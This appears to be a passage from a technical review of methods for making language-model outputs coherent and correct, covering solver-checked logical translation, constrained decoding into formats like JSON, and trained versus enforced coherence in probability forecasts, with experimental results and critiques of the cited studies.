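The choice of variables and priors remains the largest gap in the guarantee, and the experiments measured it only indirectly. Wong and colleagues used the same match results in their first two experiments but gave much less background in the second. The architecture's answers hardly changed, with an R² between the two versions of at least 0.95 for questions about strength and future matches and 0.76 for questions about effort or shooting. People's answers changed more, especially for canoe racing.

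That stability may reflect a shared template rather than a sound model of the story. Wong and colleagues attribute it to a lack of variety, since the programs stuck closely to examples in the prompt, which included finished programs for the other two sports. Until the researchers added an example of how to order events in time, the programs also did a poor job of representing an injury that affected only later matches.

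The language model's translations of the same text varied between runs. One remark was that an athlete had slept too little and could barely stay awake. In one run, the model turned this into two conditions, lack of sleep and drowsiness during the race. In another, it kept only the lack of sleep. Both programs are coherent, but they condition on different facts.

Domke's rain forecasts are the clearest measurement of disagreement between programs. For the same description and data, many predictions were near 0.36 and others were near 0.67. Estimates also changed with the description. In the coin problem, Domke described a penny as new from the mint, apparently standard or visibly bent, and the estimates of its bias after 14 heads in 20 flips differed accordingly. This is reasonable because the three descriptions contain different information.

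None of these experiments appears to have compared the programs generated from different wordings of the same question. In Large Language Bayes, each wording is a different $t$ with its own distribution over programs, so the joint distribution does not require the answers to two wordings to agree. A direct test would generate batches of programs for several paraphrases and compare the variation between wordings with the variation between repeated batches for one wording.

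Approximate inference adds errors because Domke's system estimates only a lower bound on the logarithm of each program's marginal likelihood. The weights are unaffected if the bound is equally loose for every program, but if it is 3 units looser for one program than for another, that program loses 95% of its relative weight. Stan causes a related error when a program restricts a variable to positive values, because it does not rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A program with one such half-normal prior gets half the weight it should, and a program with three gets an eighth. Domke acknowledges that some good programs probably received too little weight for this reason, but the experiments did not measure how much this changed the final answers.

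## Experiments with solver-checked reasoning

A sound logic solver, unlike approximate inference in a probabilistic program, adds no errors of its own, so experiments with solvers mostly test how well a language model translates problems into the solver's language. Solvers clearly helped the models of 2023 with deduction, and in 2026 they still helped much stronger models with scheduling and similar problems. But rewording a problem can make the model mistranslate it, often without causing a solver error.

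### From a word problem to an answer

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, described a pipeline that later systems have built on:

1. A language model sees a few worked examples and then translates the problem and the question into a formal language.
2. A solver computes the answer from the formulas.
3. If the formulas cause an error, the model reads the error message and revises them, for a limited number of rounds.
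4. A fixed rule or a language model turns the solver's output back into ordinary words.

If the formulas don't run, the system uses the model's own chain-of-thought answer instead. The results below are for GPT-4 without the revision step.

| Test | Type of problem | Chain of thought | With a solver | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Five-step deductions about invented characters | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
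| ProofWriter | Deductions of up to five steps | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | Expert-written problems in natural wording | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | Puzzles from law school admission tests | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The paper's reported 18.4% gain over chain of thought for GPT-3.5 is relative. Average accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points, from 52% to 61%. GPT-4's average rose by about 5 points, but its accuracy on PrOntoQA was much worse with the solver. On AR-LSAT, two-thirds of the translations failed to run, so most of the answers credited to the solver came from chain of thought.

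The solver helped more as the deductions got longer. On ProofWriter, its advantage over chain of thought grew from 7.1% on questions that needed no deduction to 39.4% on the set with up to five steps. LINC, a similar system that Olausson and colleagues published the same year, sends its formulas to the theorem prover Prover9. With GPT-4, LINC scored 26 points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter but did about as well as chain of thought on FOLIO.

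### Some solvers are harder to write for

Each solver has its own input language, and a model may write one much better than another. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) gave four models the same problems with three solvers, without a revision step or a fallback. On FOLIO, GPT-4o got 66.5% right with Prover9 and 36.0% with Z3.

Nearly all of that gap came from syntax. With Prover9, 84% of GPT-4o's translations ran, compared with 40% for Z3. But among the translations that ran, Z3 gave the right answer more often, about 90% of the time versus 79% for Prover9.

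No solver was best for every model. On the version of ProofWriter that allows "unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o did better with Prover9 (95.7% against 74.2%), while Gemini 1.0 Pro did better with Z3 (91.0% against 62.5%). GPT-4o also got every PrOntoQA question right with Pyke, the solver Pan and colleagues had used for that test, so GPT-4's low score in their experiment was probably due to its translations.

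These systems can also break when the model changes. Lam and colleagues tried to rerun an earlier Z3-based system on ProofWriter, but only 20% of the translations ran, down from 99%, because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket.

A system can let the model select the solver. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B selected the intended solver for 86.0% of 500 mixed problems. Some of the other selections were harmless, because two of the solvers can handle many of the same problems.

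### Three ways for a translation to fail

Pan and colleagues published several of GPT-4's mistakes, and three of them illustrate failures that a solver treats very differently.

| Failure | GPT-4's mistake | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| The formula does not parse | It wrote `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9`, which breaks the rules of the formal language | Reports an error |
| The formula parses but means something else | It confused "below" with "above" and wrote `Dan > Eve` | Solves the wrong problem |
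| The same thing appears under different names or in different forms | It wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)` for a kind of bird, which did not connect with later formulas | Often finds that the premises do not settle the question |

Error messages therefore help mainly with the first failure. They get more translations to run, but the ones that run are no more likely to capture the intended meaning. On FOLIO, revision raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. On AR-LSAT, the share rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

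Inconsistent naming is easy to miss because each formula can look correct on its own. Suppose a text says that every student passed an exam and that Ana is a pupil. A model might translate this as:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Student}(x)\rightarrow \text{Passed}(x)),\qquad \text{Pupil}(\text{Ana})$$

The solver has no formula connecting "student" with "pupil", so it can't derive from the premises whether Ana passed, and it returns "uncertain". That is a normal answer on a test like FOLIO, so nothing reveals the mistake.

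### Rewording the problem

Most logic tests don't reveal this weakness because they repeat the same words for the same thing. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewrote existing tests to vary the wording. Their program found expressions repeated within a problem, replaced them with synonyms or paraphrases, and changed the structure of some sentences. It kept only sentences that a similarity model rated close to the originals, then chose the combination with the least repetition.

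GPT-4's accuracy with a solver fell sharply:

| Test | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with a table of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% |
| LogicalDeduction | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| ProofWriter, with Prover9 | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% |

The researchers also counted how many extra names the model used for each concept. On FOLIO, GPT-4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.34. On most tests, the number of formulas that failed to parse or run changed little, but more formulas ran and gave wrong answers. LogicalDeduction was an exception, because its solver requires the model to declare every variable before using it. When GPT-4 introduced a second name without declaring it, the solver reported an error.

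Telling the models to name things consistently, with examples, made no significant difference. Names became more consistent when the model kept a table of expressions and their names as it translated, and revised earlier formulas when the table changed. With the table, GPT-4's average on FOLIO fell to 0.05 extra names per concept. Prompting Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, to keep a table lowered its accuracy on some tests, but fine-tuning it on successful examples helped on all of them.

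Ordinary documents probably vary their wording less than these tests do, since the program chose the least repetitive version. Some paraphrases may also have changed the logic slightly, although human judges gave the rewritten problems average scores of 4.3 to 4.9 out of 5 for clarity and faithfulness to the originals. In an earlier trial with hand-written changes, pronouns and other indirect references, which are common in almost any text, lowered GPT-4's accuracy the most, by about 27 points on average.

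### How well models translate single sentences

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that flawed tests have misrepresented how well models translate natural language into first-order logic. FOLIO's translation test checks whether the formulas for a whole problem lead to the right answer, so a model that mistranslates one sentence can get the same score as a model that mistranslates them all. Another test compares truth tables in a way that ignores "every" and "some", so a formula that confuses them can get full marks.

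Some of the reference answers are wrong too. The researchers examined 302 FOLIO sentences that two OpenAI models had apparently mistranslated on every attempt, and in 93 cases the reference formula was at fault. One was the formula for "Some musicians love music":

$$\exists x\,(\text{Musician}(x)\rightarrow \text{Love}(x,\text{music}))$$

This is true if anything exists that isn't a musician. One model, o3-mini, had correctly used "and" instead of the arrow.

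In the researchers' own test, the model translates a sentence into a formula using a list of names with their meanings, and Z3 checks whether the formula is equivalent to the reference. o3-mini got 94% right on 159 sentences from a logic course and 80% on 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, though the faulty references probably lowered the FOLIO score. The smaller GPT-4o-mini got 84% on the course sentences and 73% on FOLIO. The course sentences had never been public, so memorization is unlikely to explain the high scores on them.

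These results are compatible with the large drops that Li and colleagues found. Supplying the names removes the inconsistent naming that caused most of the trouble in the reworded tests. Errors also accumulate over a whole problem. If a model translates each sentence correctly 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten sentences of a problem right only 54% of the time. At 80% per sentence, the figure is 11%. (Some of those errors will not affect the answer.)

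### Checking the translation before solving

A second language model could judge whether a formula matches its sentence, but such judges are unreliable on long sentences. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested such judges on 2,000 sentences of seven to ten predicates each, half of them paired with a subtly altered formula. The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also about half of the altered ones.

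Their own checker uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules turn each reading into a formula. For example, "Every student read a book" has two readings, one where each student may have read a different book and one where they all read the same book. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to either. If the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is incomplete, the checker abstains.

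When the system solved only those problems in which the checker had approved every formula, all its answers were correct. But it left many questions unanswered:

| Test | Unchecked: answered correctly | Unchecked: accuracy when it answered | Checked: answered correctly | Checked: accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker (similar to ProofWriter) | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
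| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

On PrOntoQA the checked version answered more questions correctly, because the system could choose the approved formula from three models' translations. All three were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so stronger translators might produce approved formulas for more problems. The sentences were also simple and regular, and Clark and Katz had to set up rules for each test's conventions.

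The checker accepts any reading that the grammar allows, including unlikely ones. It approved some formulas that turned "Some A does not P" into "No A does P". It also checks each sentence separately and does not match synonyms, so it would presumably approve both formulas about Ana without connecting them.

Rejected translations were hard to repair. Of 500 such translations, trying again fixed 4.8%, and describing the likely error fixed 22.8%. Showing the model the grammar's closest formulas fixed 62.6%, but most of the translation then came from the grammar.

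Training can also target faithfulness directly. *SAT-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to write logic puzzles as formulas for a solver. On puzzles like those in training, the model got 97.2% of the answers right, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference. When the reward left out equivalence, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%. In that version, more than one puzzle in ten had a correct answer from an incorrect translation, so accuracy overstated the quality of the translations.

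### Repairing a model's beliefs

Translation matters less when a system only reconciles yes-or-no answers, since each answer is already a simple statement. BeliefBank, the 2021 system that repairs such answers with weighted MaxSAT, made them more consistent and more accurate.

Its rules were fixed in advance, but later systems get theirs from learned models. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) uses a second neural network to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It raised the accuracy of one model that answers questions about images by 5 percentage points. In *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), the language model writes the rules that support or oppose an answer and rates its confidence in them. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy stayed about the same.

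An incorrect learned rule can make answers less accurate. Suppose the second network wrongly judges that "a penguin is a bird" contradicts "a penguin cannot fly". The solver will change one of these two true answers to a false one, and the result will count as more consistent. When the rules come from the same model that is being corrected, a high consistency score shows only that the model's answers agree with its own rules.

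### Models that reason without a solver

Direct reasoning needs no translation, but it deteriorates as problems get more complex. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored each problem by its count of logical operators, weighted by type, and the number of reasoning steps it required. As the score rose, accuracy stayed fairly steady, dropped sharply over one or two narrow ranges, and ended near one third, which is what guessing would achieve when the possible answers are true, false and uncertain.

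The pattern appeared in every model tested, including DeepSeek V3.1, two small versions of GPT-4.1 and open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally held up better. Chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at nearly every level of complexity, but the sharp drop began at the same point as without it. With chain of thought, the model's accuracy was 75.5% on the simplest third of the range and 39.4% on the most complex third.

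Zhang and colleagues did not test the leading reasoning models, which may handle far more complex problems. A solver would not make mistakes in a long deduction, but complex problems also usually have more sentences to translate.

### The same model with and without a solver

The May 2026 paper *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* compares the two approaches using much stronger models. It applies weighted MaxSAT to a user's preferences instead of a model's beliefs, so the weights come from the user, not the model's confidence. The language model writes Python code that passes the constraints and preferences to a solver.

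The researchers tested 300 versions of three classic problems. *Scheduling* means putting jobs in order. *Independent set* means choosing as many points in a network as possible without choosing two that are linked. *Set cover* means choosing sets that together contain every required item, at the lowest cost. An answer counted only if it obeyed every constraint and no other answer was better. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

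| Problem | Chain of thought | Ordinary Python code | Code that calls the solver | Written plan, then code that calls the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0% | 9% | 41% | 56% |
| Independent set | 2% | 13% | 32% | 51% |
| Set cover | 33% | 45% | 76% | 82% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the solver and a plan, scoring 59%, 56% and 87%. It also did poorly without them. In the plan, the model listed the variables, constraints and preferences before writing any code. Planning helped both strong models but could hurt weaker ones. Qwen3-Coder's scheduling score fell from 22% to 4% when it planned first.

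The solver may not account for all of the improvement. The version with the solver also returned error messages to the model for up to five rounds, which probably helped. Some of the problems were also small enough to solve without a solver. One example, with six jobs and eight time slots, has 20,160 possible arrangements, and a few lines of ordinary Python could check them all. GPT-5.5's low score with ordinary code therefore suggests that it often misstated the problem or chose a poor method.

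Preferences were the hardest part to translate. With a plan and the solver, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the scheduling problems right when there were no preferences, but only 20% under two of the three sets of preferences.

Even a successful example can miss a requirement. In the six-job problem, GPT-5.5's chain-of-thought answer ran a job before its prerequisite. The solver's schedule obeyed every constraint and missed only one deadline, which was impossible to meet. But the problem also asked for the "lexicographically earliest" schedule in case of a tie, which most naturally means starting job 0 as early as possible, then job 1, and so on. The solver's schedule starts job 0 in slot 4. Running the jobs in the order 5, 0, 3, 4, 2, 1 from slot 0 starts job 0 in slot 1, obeys the same constraints and misses only the same deadline. The test accepted any schedule with the lowest penalty, so it counted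 the solver's answer as correct.

A solver is most useful for problems like these, where there are many combinations to compare and one overlooked constraint can ruin an answer. It can also help a model search for a general rule that fits a set of examples. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) first used a symbolic program to solve what it could, then gave the remaining problems to a language model. Using a solver to guide edits to the model's proposals raised the share of those remaining problems with valid rules by 13.3 to 20.7 percentage points over repeated generation, with fewer model calls. For short deductions that a strong model already gets right, the translation step can do more harm than good, as it did for GPT-4 on PrOntoQA.

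## Experiments with constrained decoding

Constrained decoding avoids the translation step that causes most errors with solvers, but forcing the form of an answer can change its content. In experiments with small models, forcing answers into JSON greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, and letting the model write freely first recovered between a third and three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Constraints helped when the rules contained information the model lacked, such as which functions exist in a software library.

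### Whether a format harms reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models perform worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found losses of 10% to 30%, including *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024). But *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Raspanti, Özçelebi and Holenderski in which a grammar made models better at translating text into logic.

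Reddy and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tests was MATH500, a set of 500 problems in areas such as algebra and geometry. The JSON format put a list of steps before the answer, so the models could still reason first.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested: answer right | JSON requested: right and valid | JSON enforced | Free draft, then JSON enforced |
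|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Requesting the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. Reddy and colleagues therefore blame the mask. But many of the right answers from prompting alone (the second column) came in broken JSON, which a program could not have read. If only valid outputs count, the mask changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points and usually raised it.

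The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly making different comparisons. The mask looks harmful compared with free text and roughly neutral compared with unenforced JSON. It looks helpful on FOLIO, where the model has to write logical formulas, because at most 1% of the unenforced outputs were both valid and right, compared with 15% to 23% of the enforced ones. But the mask lowered Qwen 14B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 91.1% to 86.4%, even though invalid outputs counted as wrong.

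Scoring problems may account for some of the differences. Answers in MATH500 often use the typesetting command `\frac`, but a JSON parser treats `\f` as a page break unless the backslash is doubled. In one example from another test, the paper marks `total - n1 + n2` as wrong, although it equals the reference answer, `total + n2 - n1`.

All six models are small and date from 2024, and current models may handle JSON much better. Within this group, though, larger size did not help, since the 14B model lost about as much as the 7B model.

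### Writing a draft first

Reddy and colleagues propose a method in which the model first answers in free text. The same model or another one then reads the question and the draft and writes the JSON under the mask. This improved accuracy for every model on every test. On GSM8K, the 1B model's accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and the 14B model's from 86.4% to 95.2%.

For the four models with reported times, the extra step made MATH500 take 13% to 46% longer than masking alone. The draft also uses more tokens, so the researchers compared the two methods using the same total number of tokens. The advantage shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4 for the 1.5B model and from 6.4 to 3.6 for the 8B model.

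The second step copies the draft's mistakes and adds new ones. In the four models checked, it corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts and introduced errors into 16% to 27% of correct ones.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a 1.5B model trained to reason at length. It got 63.2% right in free text, but 51.2% when it reasoned freely and the mask applied only to its final answer. When a different model wrote the JSON from its draft, the score was 62.6%. They conclude that masking even just the final answer lowers accuracy. But the change of model could also explain the gap between the last two scores.

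### How much probability the format permits

Reddy and colleagues explain the losses by a quantity they call *feasible mass*, the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens before masking. It is the denominator of the earlier formula for masking:

$$\alpha(x)=\sum_{v\in A(x)}p(v\mid x)$$

In one example, the model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ in a format that allows only an answer. The model would normally start with ordinary words, so the opening brace has a probability near zero and $\alpha$ is tiny. With masking, the model answered 27, the value of $2x-1$ rather than $x$. When it first wrote a draft without the constraint, it gave nearly all its probability to the correct answer, 14.

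A draft raised the average feasible mass for all six models, from 0.46 to 0.82 for the 1B model and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the 14B model. Across individual drafts, the correlation between feasible mass and a correct final answer was 0.71. In the paper's own figures, models with larger increases in feasible mass did not consistently gain more accuracy, although the paper says they did. The 1B model had by far the largest increase but tied for the smallest accuracy gain, 6 points, while the 1.5B model had a modest increase and gained almost 20 points.

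Feasible mass was also a poor way to choose between drafts. With five drafts from the 3B model, choosing the one with the highest feasible mass gave 47.0%, hardly better than the 46.8% from a single draft. A majority vote gave 50.0%.

Low feasible mass and the bias that separates masking from conditioning are different problems. If an opening brace is the only permitted token, conditioning on a valid output would also produce it with certainty, however unlikely it was. The model then has to continue from an opening it would rarely have written, and even a perfect correction for masking would not change that. A draft reduces this problem by changing the text that the model continues from.

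### Field names as instructions

The names of the fields are part of that text too. Le gave seven small models the same JSON structure with two different names for the reasoning field. One name was "steps". The other was "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The rest of the format was identical, so any program could convert one version into the other without loss. These are some of the scores on GSM8K:

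| Model | "steps" in the prompt and the output | Long name in the output only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 76.7% |

Forcing the long name only in the output raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for two. In that condition, the prompt named the field "steps" but the decoder forced the long name. This mismatch may have caused Llama 3.2 3B's drop in accuracy, since its accuracy rose when the long name appeared in both the prompt and the output.

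Most of the effects on MATH500 were too small to distinguish from chance. One exception was the DeepSeek model, whose score fell from 41.8% to 24.0% when only the output had the long name. That model's gain on GSM8K came from runs that always picked the most likely token, and with random sampling the gain became a loss of 13 points.

Le did not ask for probabilities, but the result matters for wrappers that collect them through a fixed form. Renaming a field could change the probabilities passed to a Bayesian network even though the form's logical content stays the same, so two systems with identical rules could give different answers.

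### Restoring the model's own distribution

Several methods try to remove the difference between masking and conditioning. AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, does this by backtracking. When the mask blocks `rank` in the earlier matrix function example, AdapTrack keeps `matrix` with a probability of only about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and picks another token. This lowers the overall probability of `matrix` to the corrected figure.

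Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions that have longer names in version 2 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The mask allowed only names that exist in that version. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 7.2% of the calls correctly without a constraint, 18.4% with masking and 54.9% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 21.7%, 35.6% and 49.3%. Even plain masking helps here because the list of valid names adds information that the model could not have inferred from the code.

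On ordinary programming problems, AdapTrack improved first-attempt scores by at most 5 points over masking. On one of the two test sets, two of the four models did better with no constraint than with either method. Li and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the type checker, which presumably rejected some correct code.

The method of Dang and colleagues, which uses a simpler imitation of the language model to look ahead, brought smaller gains. On SQL database queries, it scored 69.1% with eight particles (parallel outputs), compared with 67.2% for masking. With one particle, it scored 56.2%, below masking's 59.8%. Going from one particle to eight raised masking's score by more than 7 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra samples. A version that needs less computation, and only guarantees that the output will finish within its token limit, scored 69.0%.

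Özgü and colleagues predict future validity from the parser's state. They report that the gap between their outputs and the conditional distribution was, on average, four to five times smaller than with masking.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the decoding. The model generated several outputs under a grammar, and a frozen copy of it scored each one on how probable the output was given the input, and how probable the input was given the output. The second score penalizes generic outputs that leave out most of the input. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring outputs more likely, without human labels.

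The experiments tested three Llama models on classifying scientific abstracts, finding names in text, and turning English into written signs. The average gain over masking was 9.8 points on a 100-point scale. On finding names, however, the untrained 8B model scored 0.857 with *beam search*, which keeps several candidate outputs during generation, while the trained model scored 0.787 without it.

| Method | Test | Masking | With the method | Added computation |
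|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Calls to renamed functions, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 18.4% | 54.9% | 58% more model calls |
| Look-ahead with an imitation model | SQL queries, Llama 3.1 8B, eight particles | 67.2% | 69.1% | Nearly three times as long per token (timed on another test), plus a few hours of training |
| Correction from the parser's state | Bit-vector and SQL grammars | Gap to the conditional distribution | Gap four to five times smaller | At most 25% more time, plus brief training for each grammar |
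| Reinforcement learning | Finding names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.435 | 0.578 | Training for each grammar, none in use |

The gains are not comparable across rows, because the tests and models differ.

Getting closer to the model's own distribution does not always improve the answers. Tuccio and colleagues compared two methods that each drew ten outputs and scored them the same way, but only one corrected for the bias of masking. The correction raised the scores slightly on abstracts and names, but lowered the score for written signs from 0.346 to 0.302. Training on the probability of the output alone also lowered the 1B model's score for classifying abstracts from 0.384 to 0.288.

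### Code with guaranteed properties

The strongest guarantee in these experiments covers short video game scripts. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li and colleagues had a model write these scripts in sLua, a simplified version of Lua in which every variable has a declared type. Their method enforces the rules about variables and types described earlier. It can also guarantee that every completed script runs without errors and terminates, if the language and the functions supplied by the game meet further restrictions.

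A finished script may still do the wrong thing. If a designer asks for a spell that heals the player, a script that harms the player can satisfy every rule, because both effects are numbers applied to the same variable.

As with nested braces in JSON, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the model will finish writing. When the script needs a whole number, the parser accepts a string of digits of any length, followed by a symbol that ends it, such as a closing bracket. The parser never forces the model to write that symbol, so the model could in principle add digits forever.

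### Valid form and coherent content

Valid form is weak evidence that the content is right. On FOLIO, the mask made the models write grammatical formulas, but they reached the right conclusion in fewer than a quarter of cases. Guessing at random between true, false and uncertain would be right about a third of the time.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's answers to related questions agreed. A direct test would be to ask a model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite in free text, in JSON, and in JSON with different field names, then compare how far each pair is from summing to 1. Masking could increase this gap even if every output were valid, because the format might shift one answer more than the other.

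Writing a draft first would not remove a contradiction already in the draft. If a mask forced the numbers to agree when the model copied them into JSON, the first number copied would still be kept and the second changed to fit it, as in the election example, even if the second was the better estimate.

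## Trained coherence compared with enforced coherence

A mask or a projection can make two numbers agree, but without considering which has better evidence behind it. A trained model can use that evidence, but its answers aren't guaranteed to agree. Yuan and colleagues made the closest direct comparison by correcting the same forecasts both ways. Enforcement produced more coherent forecasts, while training produced more accurate ones. Most of the extra accuracy came from using the evidence, and hardly any from making the numbers agree.

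### A reconciler that reads the reasoning

The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. GPT-5.1 searched for news published before each question's release date, then gave a probability with reasons for and against. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related questions for each original question. A cluster could contain the original's negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 also forecast each of these separately.

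The reconciler was a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each question, it took the whole cluster as input, including every probability and the reasoning behind it, and the relative probability it gave to "yes" over "no" became the new forecast. Yuan and colleagues trained it on questions with known outcomes. The training loss gave about equal weight to the Brier score on the original questions, a penalty for broken relations within the cluster, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Because those forecasts contradict one another, the last term would usually leave some incoherence even after ideal training.

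The test covered 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, with half the weight on the 243 from prediction markets. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152. The table shows how much each method changed that score and the size of the violations. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should sum to one | Chains in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
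| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the probabilities and the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning as well, with no list of constraints | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Reconciler trained without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler trained without the coherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
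| Reconciler given ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Projection, a fixed rule that uses the probabilities and their logical relations, improved the Brier score by a little under 3%. The trained reconciler improved it by almost exactly as much when given the same information, and by more than three times as much when it could also read the reasoning.

The reconciler was slightly more accurate without the coherence penalty, and replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question made little difference to accuracy. Neither effect was large enough to distinguish from chance. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning, the penalty and the related questions are all necessary to improve both accuracy and coherence, but their accuracy results support only the need for reasoning.

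The reconciler's lead over a plain average of ten runs could also be chance (p = 0.21). No version read the reasoning from only one run, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing several lines of reasoning from the benefit of training on outcomes.

Neither untrained version of GPT-5.1 made the forecasts both coherent and more accurate. The version given the constraints but no reasoning satisfied every constraint but made the forecasts less accurate. The other version, which had the reasoning but no explicit constraints, improved the forecasts but left most of the contradictions in place.

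### Where projection's gain went

Projection is certain to lower the total squared error over a cluster, so a gain of only 2.8% on the original questions needs explaining. The negations show part of what happened. Suppose a model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation. Projecting this pair alone replaces $p$ with the average of $p$ and $1-q$, and both questions then have the same squared error. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the two average errors before the repair, the error afterwards is:

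$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}-\frac{\text{average of }(p+q-1)^2}{4}$$

GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, with an average squared gap of 0.047. The formula gives a score after repair of 0.164 − 0.012, or 0.152. Repairing each forecast against its negation would thus have left the score on the original questions about the same. Nearly all of the guaranteed improvement would have been on the negated questions, which served only to check the originals.

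The same formula suggests that a system can combine trained and enforced coherence. The reconciler scored 0.138 on the originals and 0.141 on the negations, with an average squared gap of 0.005. At least for negations, projecting its pairs would correct the incoherence that remained after training, making each pair sum to exactly one while leaving the score at about 0.138.

### Coherence as a route to accuracy

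Researchers have already explored the idea that coherence might improve forecasts. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues wrote ten consistency checks and applied them to models of that time. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs. A failure meant a contradiction at least as bad as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

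Models that failed more checks also tended to forecast worse. The best predictor was a check on conditional probabilities, which compares $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$ with $P(A\text{ and }B)$. The size of a model's violations on this check correlated with its Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The negation check was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

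Paleka and colleagues then tried to use the link in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model related questions and finds the prices at which a trader could make the largest guaranteed profit from the answers. Those prices are coherent, so the system reports them as its forecasts. This amounts to projection with the distance that matches the logarithmic score. The system can repeat this process on its own output, but each extra round at least doubles the number of forecasts it needs.

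After up to four rounds of repair, GPT-4o-mini's forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy across models therefore seems to arise because better models do better on both. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and one of the checks on conditional probabilities.

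Training for accuracy, on the other hand, does bring some coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it violated Paleka and colleagues' checks less, although the reward did not include consistency. Yuan and colleagues' reconciler without the coherence penalty shows the same effect. One would expect this asymmetry, since perfect accuracy requires coherence but a coherent set of forecasts can still be inaccurate.

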